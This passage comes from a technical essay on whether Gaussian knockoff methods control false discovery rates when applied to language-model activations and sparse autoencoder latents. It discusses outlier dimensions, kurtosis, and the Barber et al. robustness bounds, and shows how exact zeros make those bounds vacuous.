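A single such spike can dominate a covariance estimate. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, except that it equals 8,000 on the first token of each 1,000-token text. Its overall standard deviation is about 253. A Gaussian copy could vary by hundreds from row to row, while 99.9% of the real values stay within a few units of their usual level. In this example, dropping the first token brings the standard deviation back to 1.

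Coordinates that are large on most inputs are less of a problem. They have large means, but Gaussian knockoffs match means, so only the variation around the mean needs to be Gaussian. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied such coordinates in the last layer of eight models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if, for at least half of the inputs, its value is among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions per model, with average values about 9 to 29 standard deviations above the layer's mean magnitude.

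The same distinction affects how to read a kurtosis figure. Suppose 99 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and another is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30. Their pooled values have an excess kurtosis of about 240, although every coordinate is exactly Gaussian. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for a standard 160-million-parameter model. That figure describes the activations of a whole sublayer, so it may partly reflect differences in scale between coordinates.

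### How far training choices remove outliers

Vemula also tested two ways to reduce the outliers in models with 290 million parameters, comparing them at nearly equal prediction loss. Vemula measured the outliers by dividing the average magnitude of the largest coordinate by that of the median coordinate. Normalising the query and key vectors in the attention layers cut this ratio from 28.3 to 6.8. A new architecture with separate streams for intermediate work and the final answer cut it to 7.0 in the answer stream.

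The second change may not improve the fit of a Gaussian surrogate. In the answer stream, the dominant coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average, compared with 1.0 times in the standard model. The outlier shrank but became more specific to one position, and a mean can't account for position-specific spikes.

Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, also affects the size of activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak of activation size. The median magnitude kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11% with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activation scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay would roughly halve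 it. They also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers, which other researchers trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer. Outliers are therefore avoidable at that scale, although most of the open models that researchers study have them.

They also compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, and found no overlap in the top three outlier coordinates. A surrogate fitted to one training run could therefore put the extreme values in the wrong coordinates if reused for another run of the same architecture. Within a single run, the leading coordinates settled early and stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

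### Where a Gaussian formula holds to within 1%

Most of these studies measure maxima, and a maximum doesn't show how Gaussian the bulk of the data is. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a more direct test. They wanted to predict how many SAE features are dead, meaning that they never activate on any input, before training begins. At that point, each feature has a random direction $w$. Its value before the encoder's nonlinearity is

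$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. The first term is a fixed shift and the second varies with the input. With a ReLU encoder, a feature is dead if its shift is so negative that no input lifts it above zero.

If the varying part is Gaussian, its largest value over 100,000 inputs is about 4.26 standard deviations. This leads to a simple formula for the share of dead features:

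$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations. At $\gamma = 10$, for example, it predicts that about a third of the features are dead. With heavy tails, a rare extreme input can activate a feature that the formula counts as dead, so the formula predicts too many deaths.

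In layer 8 of ESM3, a protein model, excess kurtosis was near zero and the largest value along one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations. In layer 29, excess kurtosis was 1.11 and the largest value was 8.3 standard deviations. The median largest value over 5,000 random directions in that layer was 8.0. Dead-feature rates were within 1% of the formula's prediction in layers with excess kurtosis near zero, but 5 to 9% below it in layers with excess kurtosis above 0.5.

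Simon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the kurtosis of single coordinates and the kurtosis of random projections, so checking each coordinate, which takes little compute, also indicates how heavy the tails are in other directions. Kurtosis correlated less strongly with the formula's error, at 0.78 in absolute value for ESM3 and 0.62 for ESM2-650M, another protein model.

They consider the formula a close approximation when excess kurtosis is below about 0.3, as it is in most layers of the language, vision, protein and genomic models in their collection. This gives limited support for Gaussian surrogates in the residual stream. Excess kurtosis summarized over thousands of coordinates can stay low even if a handful have extreme tails. The formula also depends on the largest values along random directions, so its accuracy is weak evidence about other features of the joint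 distribution.

### Latents on a single token

Even if the residual stream were exactly Gaussian, SAE latents wouldn't be, because the encoder produces exact zeros however much data is collected. Some SAEs use ReLU, some use learned thresholds (JumpReLU), and some use TopK, which applies ReLU, keeps only the $k$ largest positive values and sets the rest to zero.

TopK also fixes how many latents are active on each token, provided at least $k$ have positive values. A given latent must be zero if $k$ others are active, and must be active if only $k-1$ others are. This dependence is exact when the analysis includes every latent, but much weaker when a researcher keeps only 512 of 32,768, because the number of active latents among the discarded ones can vary.

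Activation rates differ widely between latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, and measured activation rates on 100,000 new tokens. They ranked the latents by how often they fired. Over the middle of the ranking, the rate fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20. At an exponent of −1, the 1,000th most active latent fires a tenth as often as the 100th. The rarest latents fired less often than the power law predicts.

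The average activation rate in these SAEs was 0.39%, but most latents fired much less often. If the power law with exponent −1 held throughout the smallest SAE, its median latent would fire on less than 0.1% of tokens. A sample of 4,096 tokens would then contain three or four non-zero values for that latent, which is very little data for estimating its distribution or its covariance with anything else.

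Evidence about the size of active values is less direct. Peter and Søgaard found a similar power law for the mean squared activation, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. A latent's mean square is its activation rate multiplied by its mean square when active, so the similar exponents are consistent with active values being about as large in rare latents as in common ones. This evidence is weak because latents ranked by activation rate may be in a different order when ranked by mean square. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates artificial data for testing SAEs, draws each active value from a Gaussian and replaces negative draws with zero. This distribution is a modelling assumption, so the generated data can't show whether real latents follow it.

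Some SAE latents are dense, meaning they fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied these latents, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that together the two latents represent a position along one line. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents, which suggests that dense latents reflect the model's own activations.

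The covariance of two latents can be a poor guide to how often they are active together, as an opposed pair shows. Suppose the position along the line is a standard Gaussian variable $g$, and the two latents equal $\max(g,0)$ and $\max(-g,0)$. They are never active together, and their correlation is about −0.47. Two jointly Gaussian variables with the same means, variances and correlation would both be above zero on about 53% of rows. Enkhbayar ranks latents by mean activation, which favours dense ones, so opposed pairs may be more common among the 512 than in the full SAE.

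Whether a latent's activations have several modes depends partly on whether zero counts as a mode. JumpReLU outputs no values between zero and the threshold, so every latent has a spike at zero, a gap and then its active values. It is harder to tell whether the active values form clusters.

Results from Sun and colleagues hint at separate clusters of values for some dense latents and a single spread for others. Some dense latents in the middle layers stayed active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often switched when the topic changed. This could produce two clusters along the line, one on each side of zero. Other dense latents seemed to follow a continuous quantity. For one pair, the combined activation correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and others tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Continuous quantities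 like these would more naturally give a single spread of values. But these results describe what the latents respond to, and a histogram of the active values would be a much better test of how those values are distributed.

### What pooling and normalisation change

Pooling reduces the number of zeros, but less so when a latent's activations are bunched together. A latent that fires on 0.6% of tokens is active in about 11% of 20-token sentences if it fires independently on each token, but in only about 2% if it fires in runs of ten tokens. The topic-related latents above stay active over long stretches, so they would be closer to the second case.

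Averaging over many tokens can also make a common latent much more Gaussian. If a latent fires independently on 5% of tokens and always has the same value when active, its excess kurtosis falls from 15 on a single token to about 0.15 for the average over 100 tokens. For a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, however, about 90% of the 100-token averages would still be exactly zero. Taking the maximum instead of the average removes just as many zeros, but it doesn't tend to produce a bell curve as averaging does.

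Image data gives some idea of how many zeros remain after pooling. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports the share of images in which each SAE feature fires at least once, using seven datasets that include textures, birds, cars, food and flowers. Only 0.25 to 1.83% of the features that ever fired did so in more than half of the images, so at least 98% of them were still zero on half the images or more after pooling. Text may differ, especially because texts vary much more in token count than images do.

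Pooling by the maximum makes unrelated latents correlate across texts of different lengths unless the analysis accounts for length, because long texts give both latents more chances to fire. For example, suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 1% of tokens, and half the texts have 10 tokens while the other half have 100. The latents appear together in about 21% of texts, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent. Max pooling also loosens the TopK constraint, since different tokens can activate different latents and the number active per text is no longer fixed.

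Subtracting a column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation doesn't change the shape of its distribution. Kurtosis stays the same, and the point mass moves from zero to another value. But rescaling each token's vector to a standard length can change the shape. For example, if coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in half the tokens and 3 in the other half, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 1.9 across all tokens. Rescaling the tokens to the same length removes nearly all of that excess.

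Differences in overall size between tokens matter more in some models than in others. Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$, the ratio of mean to spread, before and after rescaling each token. The median increase across layers was 5.3-fold in a DINOv3 vision model, 2.5-fold in GPT-2 and 1.1-fold in ESM3. Much of the apparent spread in the first two came from these size differences.

Rescaling causes a problem for knockoffs, though. If a vector has a fixed length, the other coordinates determine the magnitude of any one. LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, also subtracts the coordinates' mean, so they sum to zero before any learned scaling. If the analysis includes every coordinate, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is therefore zero. The simplest Gaussian knockoffs are then useless because they copy the original coordinates, as they do when there are fewer sentences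 than latents.

### From single coordinates to the joint distribution

Knockoffs depend on the distribution of each feature given all the others, but most of the published statistics describe one coordinate at a time. Coordinates can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, let $X_1$ be a standard Gaussian variable, and let $X_2$ equal $X_1$ or $-X_1$ depending on a fair coin flip. Each variable is Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is zero, and the two are uncorrelated. Gaussian knockoffs would therefore be constructed as if they were independent, although each determines the magnitude of the other.

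A distribution is jointly Gaussian only if every weighted sum of its coordinates is Gaussian. In this example, $X_1 + X_2$ is exactly zero on half the rows, so a histogram of the sum would show that the two are not jointly Gaussian. The random projections that Simon and colleagues examined are a partial check of this kind. But a random direction mixes hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and such mixtures often look Gaussian even when the data are not. An SAE is trained to find directions along which activations are sparse, where a Gaussian is likely to fit worst. The agreement to within 1% is therefore weak evidence about the latents of a trained SAE.

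Peter and Søgaard describe SAE features as conditionally independent given the input, meaning that the encoder computes each feature's value from the same activation vector, so reordering the features changes nothing. Knockoffs need a different distribution, that of one latent given the other latents across a whole population of inputs. Two latents that often respond to the same phrase can be strongly dependent across those inputs. Estimating this distribution requires measuring which latents fire together and how strongly, or modeling the whole vector, for example with the diffusion models that some researchers have fitted to activations.

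## The worst-case bound and what exact zeros do to it

Any estimate of how one latent depends on the others contains some error, and Barber and colleagues bounded how much that error can raise the FDR. Their bound depends on how reliably someone who knew both the true and the assumed distribution could tell a feature from its knockoff. It is useful when the assumed distribution is extremely accurate. For a Gaussian surrogate and latents with exact zeros, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the FDR at all.

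### The odds in a single row

For one feature, with everything else in the row held fixed, let $P(x)$ be the true probability that the feature equals $x$ and $Q(x)$ the probability under the surrogate. (For continuous features, these are densities.) Suppose a row has the values $a$ and $b$ in the two columns, but we don't know which column is the original. With exact knockoffs, the two possibilities are equally likely.

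Let $K(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the knockoff generator produces the copy $b$ from the original $a$. The generator has the right symmetry if the surrogate is correct, which means that

$$Q(a)\,K(b \mid a) = Q(b)\,K(a \mid b).$$

In reality the original follows $P$, so the odds that $a$ is the original are

$$\frac{P(a)\,K(b \mid a)}{P(b)\,K(a \mid b)} = \frac{P(a)\,Q(b)}{Q(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This is Lemma 1 in the paper. It involves only the two distributions, not the generator. For a null feature, knowing the label doesn't change the odds, because the label adds no information about which column is the original.

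For example, suppose a latent is either on or off. It is on for 5% of inputs, but the surrogate's rate is 10%. When exactly one of the two columns is on, the odds that it is the original are $(0.05 \times 0.90)/(0.10 \times 0.95) \approx 0.47$, a probability of about 32%. The copy is more likely to be the one that is on because its rate is too high.

### Adding up the rows

Barber and colleagues take the logarithm of these odds in each row and add them up over all $n$ rows:

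$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}.$$

This quantity is called the observed KL divergence, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero if the surrogate is exact. Otherwise its average is positive, although it can be negative for a particular dataset.

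The sum runs over every row, so weak evidence in each row can become overwhelming in total. If the on/off latent above is independent of all the others and its copy is independent of it, each row contributes only 0.037 on average. Over 4,096 rows that adds up to 153, or odds of $e^{153}$ to 1.

Theorem 1 turns the divergences into a bound on the error rate. For the knockoff+ rule,

$$\mathrm{FDR} \;\le\; \min_{\varepsilon \ge 0}\Big\{\, q\,e^{\varepsilon} + \Pr\Big(\max_{\text{null } j} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \varepsilon\Big)\Big\}.$$

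The first term is the target level multiplied by the largest odds that a null sign is positive. The second is the probability that at least one null feature has a divergence larger than $\varepsilon$. Here is the first term at $q = 0.1$.

| Largest divergence $\varepsilon$ | Highest chance that a null sign is positive | $q\,e^{\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.16 |
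| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2.3 | 91% | 1.00 |

At 2.3 the bound reaches 1, and every procedure has an FDR of at most 1 anyway.

To see how much error this permits, suppose that all 512 latents in a study like Enkhbayar's are null, independent and active on exactly 5% of inputs, and that the surrogate has the same wrong activation rate for each. With 4,096 rows and independent copies, the full bound is roughly as follows.

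| Assumed activation rate | Average divergence of a latent | Bound on the FDR at $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5.01% | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 5.1% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 5.5% | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 153 | 1 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points makes the bound nearly useless. The average divergence with that error is only 0.09, but the bound depends on the largest divergence among 512 latents. Estimating a 5% rate with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 47,500 inputs, and reducing the standard error to 0.01 points takes about 4.75 million. With 4,096 inputs, the standard error is 0.34 points.

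The theorem also has a version that covers only some of the features. Among the reported features, the expected share that are both null and have a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ is no more than $q\,e^{\varepsilon}$, so a few badly copied features don't invalidate the guarantee for the well-copied ones. The bound is hard to use in practice because calculating a divergence requires the true distribution, and a researcher who had that could generate exact knockoffs.

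### Why the bound holds

The original proof of FDR control treated the signs of null features as fair, independent coin flips. If the surrogate is wrong, the signs may be neither fair nor independent, so Barber and colleagues needed a different argument.

The argument starts with a single null feature and a hypothetical observer who sees all the data, including the label, but doesn't know which of the feature's two columns is the original. Swapping the columns flips the sign of $W_j$ and changes no other $W$ value, so the observer can calculate everything about the $W$ values except the sign of $W_j$. The odds that the sign is positive are the product of the odds in the individual rows. The logarithm of that product is the value that $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ takes if the sign is positive. If that value is at most $\varepsilon$, the sign is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to be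 positive as negative.

The second step carries this over to the whole list. Let $V$ be the number of null features in the list with divergence at most $\varepsilon$, and let $M_0$ be the number of null features whose statistics are at or below minus the threshold. As in the exact case, the knockoff+ rule ensures that the features counted by $V$ make up at most a fraction $q \cdot V/(1+M_0)$ of the list. It remains to show that $V/(1+M_0)$ has an expected value of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

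The difficulty is that the threshold depends on all the signs at once. Barber and colleagues deal with this by giving each null feature its own threshold $T_j$, the one that the rule would have chosen if $W_j$ had been positive. It equals the real threshold whenever $W_j$ is positive, and it doesn't depend on the sign of $W_j$. They can then replace each positive null with a negative one of the same size, at a cost of at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$:

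$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{1+M_0}\right] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{\text{null } j} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_j \le -T_j\}}{1 + \#\{\text{null } k \ne j : W_k \le -T_j\}}\right].$$

If $m$ null features satisfy $W_j \le -T_j$, each of them contributes $1/m$, so the sum is 1. If none do, the sum is 0. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

In *Gold after Randomized Sand*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted this argument to questions such as whether two features have equal effects, and obtained a bound of the same form.

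### How accurate the surrogate has to be

The table of activation rates covers one simple kind of error. Lemma 3 in Barber and colleagues' paper covers errors of any shape, as long as they are small everywhere. Suppose that $\log(P/Q)$ varies by at most $\delta$ over all the values a feature can take, whatever the other features are. Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/p$, no feature has a divergence above

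$$2\delta\sqrt{n \log p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\delta^2.$$

With 4,096 rows and 512 latents, $\sqrt{n \log p}$ is about 160, so this limit is $320\,\delta + 2048\,\delta^2$. It equals 0.1 when $\delta$ is about 0.0003. The ratio of true to assumed probability may therefore vary by only about 0.03% across all values of every latent. For an on/off latent with a true rate of 5%, the assumed rate would have to be between 4.9985% and 5.0015%.

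That is stricter than necessary for sparse latents, as the table's 5.01% row shows. A sparse on/off latent and its copy are both zero in most data rows, and those rows contribute nothing to the divergence. But the lemma gives the right idea of how the requirement tightens with sample size. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of labelled rows halves it. Collecting more labels increases power, but with a fixed surrogate it also makes the bound worse.

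Even if the features really are Gaussian, a researcher has to estimate their covariances. Lemma 5 covers this case. Let $\Theta$ be the true precision matrix, $\tilde\Theta$ the estimate, and $\Theta_j$ and $\tilde\Theta_j$ their $j$th columns. The relevant error is

$$\delta_\Theta = \max_j\; \Theta_{jj}^{-1/2}\,\big\|\Theta^{-1/2}(\tilde\Theta_j - \Theta_j)\big\|_2,$$

and with probability at least $1 - 1/p$ the largest divergence is at most about $4\,\delta_\Theta\sqrt{n \log p}$. To keep it at 0.1 with the same $n$ and $p$, $\delta_\Theta$ can be at most about 0.00016.

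For independent latents with variance 1, $\delta_\Theta$ is the length of the error vector in the worst column, which has 512 entries. An estimate from $N$ separate inputs has an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in each entry, so the length is about $\sqrt{512/N}$. Getting it down to 0.00016 would take about 20 billion inputs.

A method that exploits sparsity can work with far less data. If each column of the precision matrix has at most $s$ non-zero entries, Barber and colleagues show that a penalised estimate, the graphical lasso, is accurate enough when $N$ is much larger than $n\,s\,(\log p)^2$. That is about 160,000 times $s$ here, although the formula leaves out constants that could be large. All these figures are sufficient conditions for a useful bound, and the FDR may be acceptable with much less data.

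Errors in the shape of the distribution are far larger than these tolerances. Suppose a feature follows a Laplace distribution, the surrogate is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and the copy is independent of the original. The average divergence is then about 0.13 per row. The total passes 2.3 after about 18 rows and reaches about 530 over 4,096 rows.

Fan, Gao and Lv (2023), in *ARK*, did a similar calculation for features from a t distribution, which approaches a Gaussian as its degrees of freedom $\nu$ increase. They found that the excess FDR in the bound vanishes only if $\nu^2$ is much larger than $n$ times the smaller of $n$ and $p$. In a study the size of Enkhbayar's, $\nu$ would have to be much larger than 1,450, which means an excess kurtosis far below about 0.004. Simon and colleagues regarded their Gaussian formula as a close approximation for excess kurtosis up to about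 0.3, so activations that are Gaussian enough for their purpose can be much too heavy-tailed for this bound.

In the published version of their paper, Barber and colleagues also assume throughout that the surrogate is fixed in advance or independent of the data in the analysis, for example because it comes from a separate unlabelled sample. Enkhbayar estimated the covariances from the same 4,096 sentences used in the regression, so the theorem wouldn't apply to that study even if the latents were Gaussian.

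Reusing the data isn't necessarily harmful, though. Cao and colleagues also reused theirs in simulations with 100 Gaussian features, and both their method and ordinary knockoffs controlled the FDR at every sample size they tried.

### One zero identifies the original

So far the divergence has been large but finite. With exact zeros and a Gaussian surrogate, it is infinite.

Barber and colleagues assume that a feature and its knockoff are either both discrete or both continuous, and that the true and assumed distributions allow the same set of values. They write that the theory extends to other cases but don't present the extension. An SAE latent with a Gaussian knockoff violates both assumptions, because the latent has a point mass at zero and is never negative, while the knockoff is continuous and can take any real value.

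Suppose a latent is active on 5% of inputs, and in some row one column contains exactly 0 and the other contains 0.3. This row is ordinary if the first column is the original, but if the second is the original, the Gaussian generator must have produced a copy equal to exactly 0, which has probability zero. The odds from Lemma 1 are therefore infinite, and this one row identifies the original.

About 3,890 of the 4,096 rows would be like this. Frequently active latents have the problem too. Of the ten top-ranked latents Enkhbayar lists, the most active fires on 74% of inputs, which still leaves more than 1,000 rows with an exact zero.

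For any $\varepsilon$, the probability that some null latent has a divergence above $\varepsilon$ is now practically 1. The second term of the bound is therefore 1, and Theorem 1 guarantees only that the FDR is at most 1. The version for well-copied features doesn't help, because it excludes any latent with a zero in its column.

Making the copies more like the originals helps with heavy tails but not with exact zeros. A continuous feature and a copy with correlation 0.98 usually have similar values, so the log odds in most rows are small. But a Gaussian copy this close to the original is still almost never exactly zero, so the divergence stays infinite unless the copy is identical to the original, and then the method has no power.

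The guarantee fails completely for a simple statistic that measures a column's importance by the number of exact zeros in it. Swapping a latent with its copy flips the sign of $W_j$, so the knockoff filter allows this statistic. Every latent has more zeros than its Gaussian copy, so all 512 values of $W$ are positive. The estimated share of false discoveries is $1/512$, and the procedure reports every latent. If the labels were coin flips, every discovery would be false and the FDR would be 1. The bound of 1 therefore cannot be lowered if it must hold for all statistics.

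### Adding noise to the zeros

Adding a little random noise to the latent makes its values continuous and removes the exact zeros. The theorem's formal assumptions then hold and the divergence becomes finite, but it is still enormous.

The latent in the earlier example equals 2 on 5% of rows and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.44. After adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, many rows have an original value within a few thousandths of zero and a Gaussian copy near −0.3. For the original to be at −0.3, the noise would have to be 300 standard deviations from its mean. The logarithm of the noise's density at that point is about −45,000, so one such row adds about 45,000 to a sum that has to stay below 2.3.

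With enough noise, the column becomes nearly Gaussian. Suppose all 512 latents are independent and distributed like this one, and the researcher adds Gaussian noise to every value before fitting the surrogate. An approximation based on skewness, the main remaining departure from a Gaussian, suggests that the noise needs a standard deviation about 8 times the latent's own to reduce the largest divergence to 1, and about 17 times to reduce it to 0.1.

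If the added noise has 17 times the column's original standard deviation, it makes up 99.6% of the resulting variance, and detecting a given effect takes about 280 times as many rows. Those extra rows would raise the divergence again, which would require still more noise.

That much noise would also change which latents are null. If it hid most of the "superb" latent's values, the exclamation-mark latent would become a correct discovery, as it does when the analysis leaves out the "superb" latent.

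Another simple idea is to replace negative copies with zero. For the same latent, the copies are then zero on 41% of rows, compared with 95% for the original. If latents and copies are independent, this difference alone adds about 1.8 per row to the divergence on average, so the total typically passes 2.3 within a few rows.

### What the converse proves

If a surrogate has a large divergence, could a cleverer proof still guarantee a low FDR? Theorem 3 rules this out for guarantees that cover every procedure. Suppose that for some feature the divergence is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $c$. Then Barber and colleagues can construct a selection procedure whose FDR is exactly $q$ if the surrogate is correct, but at least

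$$q\,\big(1 + c\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})\big)$$

under the true distribution.

The construction is simple. They let the label be independent of all the features, so that every discovery is false and the FDR is just the probability of reporting anything. The procedure generates a knockoff for the one badly modelled feature and calculates its divergence. It then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability $2q$, and reports the feature if the coin is heads and the divergence is positive. (A divergence of exactly zero leads to a report with probability $q$.)

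If the surrogate is correct, the original and the copy are exchangeable, so the divergence is as likely to be positive as negative, and the probability of a report is $2q \times \tfrac12 = q$. If the surrogate is wrong, the divergence is positive more often.

When $c$ is close to 1 and $q = 0.1$, this lower bound is 0.1095 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the first term of the upper bound is 0.1105. Because the two nearly match, the divergence is the right measure of the worst case across all procedures when errors are small. The gap widens as $\varepsilon$ grows, with values of 0.16 and 0.27 at $\varepsilon = 1$. When the divergence is infinite, the lower bound is 0.2 and the upper bound is 1.

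The lower bound cannot exceed $2q$, because the procedure reports nothing unless the coin comes up heads. This limit doesn't apply to other procedures, as the zero-counting statistic shows. The theorem also doesn't prove that an ordinary knockoff analysis fails, because the procedure in the theorem doesn't use the knockoff filter, ignores the label, and needs the true distribution to calculate the divergence.

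### What a particular statistic can detect

Barber and colleagues say their bound is a worst case. It covers every statistic that changes sign under a swap, including those designed to exploit flaws in the knockoffs. Researchers normally choose a statistic to find strong relationships with the label, and Barber and colleagues expect the FDR in practice to be lower than the bound. They write that a small divergence is "sufficient, but by no means necessary" for FDR control. An infinite divergence therefore doesn't show that Enkhbayar's list contains too many false discoveries.

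The bound is so pessimistic because the divergence uses all 4,096 values in each column, while the filter uses only one number per feature. That reduction may discard much of the evidence about which column is the original.

Theorem 2 makes this precise. Fix a statistic $W$, and let $E_1, \dots, E_p$ be any measures of knockoff quality such that, for every null feature and every $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

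$$\Pr\big(W_j > 0,\ E_j \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, |W_j|, W_{-j}\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big(W_j < 0 \,\big|\, |W_j|, W_{-j}\big),$$

where $W_{-j}$ stands for all the other $W$ values. Theorem 1 then holds with $E_j$ in place of $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$. The condition concerns only how far the sign of $W_j$ can tilt once its size and the other $W$ values are known. The observed KL divergence always satisfies it, but for a particular statistic a much smaller measure may do so too.

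The paper's example is a statistic that uses each column only through its product with the label, $X_j^\top Y = \sum_i X_{ij} Y_i$. Here $E_j$ is the log odds of a swap given the two sums instead of the two columns.

The difference can be very large. For example, a dataset might have 4,096 rows, half positive reviews (+1) and half negative (−1), and a latent that is independent of the label and the other latents. If the latent is active on 5% of rows, with values close to 2, its excess kurtosis is about 15, and a single row is enough to distinguish the latent from a Gaussian copy.

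But $X_j^\top Y$ is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so it is very nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about $15/4096$, or 0.004. The copy's sum is Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Even if all 512 latents were like this, the largest $E_j$ would almost certainly be well below 0.1, and the bound would be only slightly above $q$.

This calculation requires that the latents are independent, that the means and variances are correct, and that the statistic uses only these sums. Averaging also works less well for rare latents. A latent that is active on 0.1% of rows has only about four non-zero values in 4,096 rows, and a sum of four values may not look Gaussian at all.

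Enkhbayar's penalised logistic regression is a harder case because its coefficients depend on the complete columns and on how those columns relate to each other. Barber and colleagues left specific statistics, such as lasso coefficients, to later work, and Fan and colleagues have since proved robustness results for some of them.

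## Why Gaussian knockoffs often work anyway

A single exact zero makes the observed KL divergence infinite, but it may barely affect a regression. A latent's exact 0 and its copy's 0.001 contribute almost equally to any correlation or coefficient. In *ARK*, Fan and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the values are instead of how easily they can be told apart.

### Pairing Gaussian copies with exact ones

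Their method is called coupling. It generates the Gaussian copies $\hat X$ and a set of exact knockoffs $\tilde X$ from the same random numbers, so that the two sets have similar values. Researchers never have to construct the exact set, because the proof only needs one to exist. The gap between the sets is the root-mean-square difference in the worst column:

$$\Delta = \max_j \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\hat X_{ij} - \tilde X_{ij})^2}.$$

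The smallest average gap that any coupling can achieve is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the KL divergence, it is small between a point mass at zero and a very narrow bell curve around zero.

If Gaussian knockoffs are close to exact ones, the statistics computed from them are close too. Suppose every $W_j$ is within $b$ of its value under exact knockoffs. Then the number of null features with $W_j \ge t$ lies between the exact counts at $t+b$ and $t-b$, and the same holds with signs reversed for $W_j \le -t$. Exact knockoffs give symmetric null statistics, so the two counts nearly match as long as few null statistics lie within $b$ of $t$ or $-t$. The proof also requires the null statistics to be only weakly dependent and the number of strong signals to grow.

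How small the gap $\Delta$ must be depends on the statistic. The marginal correlation statistic compares $|X_j^\top Y|$ with $|\hat X_j^\top Y|$. When features are correlated, it requires $\Delta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The debiased lasso, which corrects lasso coefficients for the shrinkage caused by the penalty, is less sensitive. If $s$ features are relevant, $\Delta$ only has to be small compared with $1/s$, up to logarithmic factors.

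The theorem bounds the FDR by $q$ only in the limit of many rows. It gives no bound for a particular dataset, whereas the bound of Barber and colleagues holds at every sample size.

### How many degrees of freedom

Fan and colleagues apply this to features with a multivariate t distribution, where each row is a Gaussian vector divided by a random scale that all its features share. Their coupling uses the same Gaussian noise for both sets of copies and divides the exact set by the row's scale. With independent features, the gap between the two sets is about $1/\sqrt{2\nu}$ for $\nu$ degrees of freedom, or 0.1 at $\nu = 50$.

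The earlier figure of 1,450 degrees of freedom for the KL route, with 4,096 rows and 512 features, also comes from this multivariate distribution. The introduction to *ARK* describes independent entries, but the proof uses a shared scale, which makes the requirement much stricter. With a shared scale, an observer can estimate the scale from the other 511 features in a row and recognise a copy that ignores it. For independent t-distributed columns, an expansion for large $\nu$ gives an average divergence of about $1.5\,n/\nu^2$. The KL route then requires $\nu$ to be far above $\sqrt n = 64$, which means an excess kurtosis well below 0.1, compared with 0.004 for the shared scale.

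For the debiased lasso in a linear model with $s$ relevant features, coupling needs $\sqrt\nu$ to be much larger than $s(\log p)^{1+1/\gamma}$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom and $\gamma$ is a technical constant below 1. With 512 features, $\nu$ must be far above about $1{,}500\,s^2$. Coupling therefore has no advantage over the KL route here even if only one feature is relevant, and with ten relevant features it needs a hundred times as many degrees of freedom. Fan and colleagues claim an advantage only when there are at least as many features as rows. With a million of each and one relevant feature, the KL route needs $\nu$ far above 1,000,000, while coupling needs it far above about 36,000.

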